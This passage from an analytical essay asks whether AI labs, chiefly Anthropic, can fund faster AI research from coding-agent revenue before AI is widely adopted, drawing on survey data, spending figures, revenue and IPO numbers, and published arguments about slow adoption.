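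Making models cheaper and faster still helps research somewhat. Anthropic promoted Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for their efficiency, and a model that needs half as many chips per request lets a researcher run twice as many agents on the same hardware. Efficiency helps less with problems that no number of current agents can solve, such as choosing a research direction.

Research also needs reliability, since an agent that runs experiments overnight must not break things. Some customers, though, want limits that researchers may not want. A developer at a large Wall Street bank told Mint that greater autonomy made him uneasy because it would be harder to tell who was accountable if something went wrong. But Cat Wu, head of product for Claude Code, said that Anthropic's models were meant to become more independent over time. If regulated companies came to account for most sales, the lab might have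 to spend more on approval steps and audit records, which would do little to speed up research.

Office work is probably coding's most serious competitor for a lab's attention, because its market is much larger than the market for software. Suppose a lab spends 80 units of training effort on coding and 20 on office tasks, and that all of the coding effort helps research but only a fifth of the office effort does. Research then benefits from 84 units of effort. If the lab splits the same 100 units evenly between coding and office tasks, that falls to 60. Research would be no worse off if the new office customers paid for 40% more training effort in total, since 60 × 1.4 is 84.

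So office demand slows research only if it draws effort away from coding faster than it adds to the budget. So far, office users have paid much less per person than heavy users of Claude Code, which gives Anthropic a reason to keep coding a priority. If that changed, revenue could grow for years while research fell further behind what a focus on coding would have achieved with the same money.

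## Whether this growth can do without broad adoption

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times as high as a year earlier. Over roughly the same year, the share of US firms using AI rose from 17% to 25%. Revenue therefore grew mainly because each customer spent far more, which fits the argument's conclusion that it can grow this way. This can continue only if software customers can keep raising their spending and the money for it doesn't depend on broad adoption elsewhere.

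### How broadly businesses use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of firms whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. The share that did rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the results by the consultant Kent Applied. The Bureau then replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its question because of an executive order (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The share barely moved after the change, reaching 25.0% in the two weeks to November 1, so the comparison over the year is probably fair.

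A count of firms gives a corner shop the same weight as a national bank. Willison averaged six surveys and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% to 24% of firms with fewer than 50. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18% of firms used AI around the start of 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment.

Other sources report much higher adoption because they cover different businesses. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, found regular use in nearly nine out of ten organisations, but more than a third of its respondents worked for companies with over $1 billion in revenue. According to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026), 55.9% of businesses on Ramp's platform paid for AI in September, but Ramp's customers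 lean towards start-ups and technology firms. The Census survey has a response rate of only about 10%, but it covers all kinds of employers, so it is the best guide to the typical US business.

Most of this use is shallow. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). More than two-thirds regularly used AI themselves, but they averaged only 1.5 hours a week. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of former participants in a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations.

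Use also varies by sector and by the kind of work. In May, 39.7% of firms in the information sector and 33.9% in finance and insurance used AI, compared with about 14% in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Health care was slightly above the national average in October, so AI use is not limited to technical businesses. Agents have spread less, with 12% of respondents reporting that they were scaling them up in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing, according to McKinsey figures cited in IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

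So far, AI has had little visible effect on output. Nine in ten executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey said AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. They answered before most of 2026's growth in agents, but McKinsey's survey from May and June also found little progress. In that survey, 37% of respondents credited AI with some of their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier.

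AI use in late 2026 fell well short of broad adoption. But the share of US firms using AI was rising by nearly eight percentage points a year, and at that pace half would use it by early 2030. Software customers might have to support the labs' growth for only a few years before the wider economy started to contribute much more.

### How much software customers could pay

Developers' pay gives a rough idea of how much customers might spend on coding agents, since a company that pays a developer $100,000 is unlikely to pay many times that for an agent that does the same work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.7 million software developers in 2024 and put their median pay at about $133,000. Multiplying the two gives a US wage bill of roughly $226 billion. The real total is somewhat higher, because very high salaries pull the average above the median.

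No official count of developers covers the whole world. The research firm SlashData estimated that there were about 36 million professional developers in 2025. If we assume the 34 million or so outside the US earn $30,000 on average, the worldwide wage bill is about $1.25 trillion. The worldwide estimates below would rise or fall almost in proportion to that assumed average.

The last column of the table applies worldwide an estimate that Anthropic has 54% of the enterprise coding market. The estimate comes from Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor.

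| Share of developers' pay spent on AI | US total | World total | Anthropic's part of the world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $23 billion | $125 billion | $67 billion |
| 20% | $45 billion | $250 billion | $135 billion |
| 50% | $113 billion | $625 billion | $337 billion |

Anthropic's October run rate of about $81 billion already equals 36% of the US wage bill, or 6.5% of the worldwide one, though much of this revenue may come from outside software.

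Anthropic's computing bills are a harder test. About $452 billion of its commitments falls due before the end of 2030, an average of roughly $106 billion a year. According to Business Today's *Anthropic's $1.4 trillion IPO faces a $901 billion question* (2026), the brokerage Ashika estimates that Anthropic needs $1.20 to $1.25 of revenue for each dollar of committed computing to break even. At that ratio, it needs about $130 billion a year. If software customers had to supply all of it, revenue equal to 10% of developers' pay would be far too little, 20% would be just enough, and 50% would let Anthropic take on much larger commitments.

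Even 20% would come to about $2,200 a month for a US developer on median pay, while the heaviest Claude Code users on Claude Enterprise cost up to $1,500. A few companies already spend far more. SaaStr reports that among the top 1% of firms on Ramp by AI spending, the median was $9,568 per employee in September, an annual rate of about $115,000, which is close to a US developer's median pay. The median firm on Ramp spent $15.70 per employee a month.

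The estimate leaves out software that used to be too expensive to write. Suppose a bank wants 100 small internal tools that would each take $50,000 of developers' time, but only ten are worth that much, so it builds those ten for $500,000 in wages. If agents cut the cost to $5,000 each and all 100 become worthwhile, the bank still spends $500,000, but most of it can now go to a lab. If seeing the cheap tools leads its staff to think of 50 more worth building, the bank spends $750,000.

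The estimate also excludes people who were never programmers. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents, and 39% of those in health care, said their organisations had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents. A hospital manager who builds a scheduling tool adds to a lab's software revenue without being one of the 1.7 million developers. But if most of the hospital's departments built and relied on such tools, the hospital would be using AI deeply, and the revenue would no longer be evidence of growth without broad adoption.

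Competition could push revenue well below these estimates. Wages measure what customers might save, but rival labs can undercut each other until customers keep most of the savings. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) found that the effective price of a million tokens fell 41% between its March peak and September. At that price, customers must use about 70% more tokens for the labs to earn the same amount.

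### Whether demand has levelled off

Software customers could stop increasing their spending long before it reaches 20% of developers' pay, and Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter raised that possibility. The press first reported quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion, and the amended filing gave a slightly higher figure.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Added since previous quarter | Growth |
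|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | | |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $6.8 billion | 144% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $5.4 billion | 47% |

Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, argued that Anthropic's monthly revenue barely grew between July and September. The company's run rates suggest slow growth rather than none in those months. Its run rate rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion at the end of July, then by about 4.5% a month to about $71 billion at the end of September. In October it rose about 14%.

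Growth of 14% a month would compound to 48% over three months, almost the same as the third quarter's growth. October is therefore good evidence against a stall, but it doesn't show a return to the spring's pace. Ehsan (2026) points out in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* that a single strong month can inflate the run rate, and that the filing warns its growth will slow, possibly sharply.

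Lower prices explain some of the slowdown. SaaStr calculates that Anthropic would have needed about $1.44 billion more revenue in the third quarter to match its second-quarter growth in dollars. Price cuts cost it $600 million, roughly 40% of that gap. Summer holidays may explain another part, since many engineers take August off. SaaStr estimates that the December holidays reduce a quarter's spending by about 3%. The same percentage drop in summer would have cost Anthropic about $500 million, another 35% of the gap.

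Price cuts and holidays explain much less of the fall in the growth rate. If revenue had grown by 144% again, it would have reached about $28 billion in the third quarter, $11 billion more than it did. They could account for only about a tenth of that difference. But no company can grow by 144% a quarter for long, so the lower rate doesn't show that customers had as much AI as they wanted.

A shortage of chips, rather than a saturated market, may also have limited Anthropic's revenue. Companies with more customers than they can serve don't usually cut prices, but Anthropic did so partly by releasing new model versions. If those versions needed fewer chips per task, Anthropic could have lowered prices and still been unable to meet demand. Some customers may also have moved to OpenAI, which would slow Anthropic's growth without shrinking the market for coding agents.

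Customers' choice of models is better evidence of a limit on spending. Ramp heard from businesses that had made cheaper models the default for all staff. Frontier models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45%. A month after Fable 5 came out at twice the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, it made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI*. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, called this a new upper bound on what businesses would pay. Customers may therefore keep handing more work to agents while paying little extra for the most capable models, the ones researchers want most.

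The top 1% of firms account for about 80% of Ramp customers' spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Spending per employee at these firms fell 13% in August, then recovered most of the loss in September. Ramp warns that estimates for such a small group are volatile, and revisions to its data raised the July figure from about $8,000 to nearly $9,900. That change is larger than the August drop, so it's unclear from these figures whether demand has levelled off.

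Analysts expected growth to continue more slowly. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investor site, reports their consensus forecast of Anthropic's revenue as $54.6 billion in 2026 and $126.9 billion in 2027. The 2026 forecast leaves about $21.4 billion for the fourth quarter, only slightly more than the $20.3 billion Anthropic would take in over three months at October's run rate. The 2027 forecast is close to the $130 billion a year that Anthropic needs on average to break even on its commitments.

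Anthropic also raised $107.3 billion, including a private placement, when it went public on November 19 at $83 a share, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). That exceeds the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year to September 2027, so Anthropic could keep its research going through several weak quarters. A week after the IPO, the shares were trading at about $80.50, but many other technology shares had also fallen, so the drop is weak evidence about demand for coding agents.

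### Where software customers get their money

Growth that appears to need only software customers might still depend on the wider economy, because those customers have to earn the money they spend on AI. The bank pays for its new payments program out of interest and fees. It can earn that money even if its borrowers don't use AI, so it depends on the wider economy but not on the economy's adoption of AI.

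By contrast, a start-up that sells an AI claims handler to insurers can't go on paying for the coding agents that build its product if insurers don't adopt AI. Its investors can cover the bill for a while, but only because they expect insurers to buy later.

Companies like the start-up probably supply a substantial part of coding revenue. According to TechInformed, venture-backed businesses on Ramp spent a median of $76 per employee each month on AI, while those owned by private equity firms spent $7. These figures don't measure how much of a lab's revenue comes from start-ups, or how many of the start-ups sell AI products.

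Suppose companies that rely on wider AI adoption supply 40% of coding revenue, and disappointing sales force them to halve that spending. Coding revenue would then fall by 20%. A lab growing at 14% a month would make up the loss in less than two months, but one growing at 10% a year would need more than two years. So this dependence did little harm while growth was fast, but it would matter much more if growth slowed.

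Coding agents could also hurt the software companies that buy them. If a hospital uses an agent to build a tool instead of buying one for $1 million, it might pay a lab $200,000. If the software company that lost the sale spends 5% of its revenue on agents, it cuts that spending by $50,000. The lab still gains $150,000, but more of its revenue now comes from outside the software industry and depends on how widely other industries use AI.

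Investors depend on broad adoption more directly. Morningstar's estimate that Anthropic's shares are worth $92 assumes that annual revenue will rise nearly sevenfold in five years, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's slide tests Wall Street's lofty bets on future AI profits* (2026). Revenue would then grow from the $54.6 billion that analysts expect for 2026 to about $380 billion a year, equal to 30% of all developers' pay worldwide. According to Mint, Anthropic's filing cites an estimate that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion by 2031, and suggests that this is probably too low. Investors who bought its shares were therefore paying mostly for growth outside software.

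Investors who expect broad adoption can fund research years before it happens. If the wider economy is then still slow to adopt AI, Anthropic will find it harder to sell more shares, and the amount of computing it can use for research will depend on what customers pay at that time.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. A lab may improve a method in months, but a hospital must then find a product that uses it reliably, connect it to patient records, retrain staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. They compare AI with electricity, which brought factories large gains only after owners had redesigned buildings and work around electric motors, a process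 that took decades.

The surveys fit this account well. Many firms have tried AI, but few have reorganised their work around it, and most executives see no effect on productivity. These findings are compatible with the argument's conclusion, which is about what labs can achieve while adoption is slow.

Narayanan and Kapoor challenge that conclusion, arguing that slow adoption also slows innovation. Developers learn what a system lacks by watching it work in real organisations, where much of the important knowledge is unwritten. Makers of self-driving cars, for example, had to gather experience on real roads gradually because mistakes could kill people. If AI has to learn this way in medicine, law and manufacturing, a lab can't advance much faster in those fields than cautious organisations allow.

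Coding avoids much of this difficulty because tests catch many mistakes before they do harm, and thousands of companies already give agents real work. In AI research, the lab itself is the adopter. It can let an agent work in its own codebase the day training ends, and its staff can see at once where the agent fails. Slow adoption by hospitals should therefore delay progress in medical AI much more than progress in coding or AI research.

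Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that more research activity means more progress. They point out that the number of AI papers has grown exponentially while researchers have tended to work on the same popular ideas. Agents may make this worse, because the agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment proposed very similar methods. Kapoor later helped write the study in which expert reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers.

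METR's findings at Anthropic are the main evidence on the other side. METR estimated that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as before, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the extra activity achieved little. But Narayanan and Kapoor would expect AI to improve fastest on such tasks, so the estimate doesn't refute their view of harder ones.

They later narrowed the disagreement in a joint essay with several of the AI 2027 forecasters, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Both sides agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until much more general systems arrived, and that such systems would not be normal if companies deployed them soon. They still disagreed about when that might happen. If AI research can advance quickly on software income alone, those systems could arrive while most firms are still working out how to use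 today's systems.

### Whether broad automation has to come first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett object for almost the opposite reason. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), written for Epoch AI, they expect AI to change the economy enormously, but mostly by doing ordinary work. By official estimates, private research accounts for only a small part of US productivity growth, so they think speeding up research would add less to the economy than automating a broad range of jobs.

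Their second argument is that an AI system able to do a researcher's whole job would have most of the skills needed for other jobs too. Besides reasoning about problems, researchers manage long projects, work with other people and, in many fields, handle equipment. Erdil and Barnett therefore expect AI to automate a large part of the economy before it fully automates research, or at about the same time.

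Soon after publishing the essay, they helped found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. The company estimated that workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year. Software developers earn about 2% of that, so a lab with an agent that could do most jobs would have a strong reason to concentrate on the other 98%.

Their first argument doesn't count against the conclusion, because a lab needs only enough income to pay for its research, not most of the value that AI could create. A small, well-paid occupation may provide that income for a while. The conclusion also doesn't require full automation, since Anthropic's research sped up to 1.9 times its earlier pace while people still chose the projects.

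AI research is also unusual in that it involves no test tubes or clinical trials, and many of its results come with a score. An agent could therefore do most of it without being able to work in a biology laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues call the skills for this kind of work narrow capabilities and distinguish them from the broad ones needed across the economy. In their model, AI can get better at optimising AI systems without improving much at other valuable work.

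If Erdil and Barnett are right about skills, AI will be able to do most jobs by the time it can do all of a researcher's work. But regulation and slow diffusion can keep people in jobs that AI could do, as Cunningham and colleagues note, so research could be fully automated years before AI is broadly adopted.

Their objection is stronger over a longer period, because it concerns how much money research will eventually need. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic was spending about $39 billion a year on computing. If customers worldwide spent 20% of developers' pay on AI and Anthropic kept its share of the market, its income from them could support about $110 billion a year in computing. A computing bill that doubled annually would reach that limit in early 2028. If customers spent 50% of developers' pay, the bill would reach the higher limit in mid-2029. After that, Anthropic's spending on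 computing could keep doubling only if it was paid for by customers outside software, or by investors who expected revenue from those customers.
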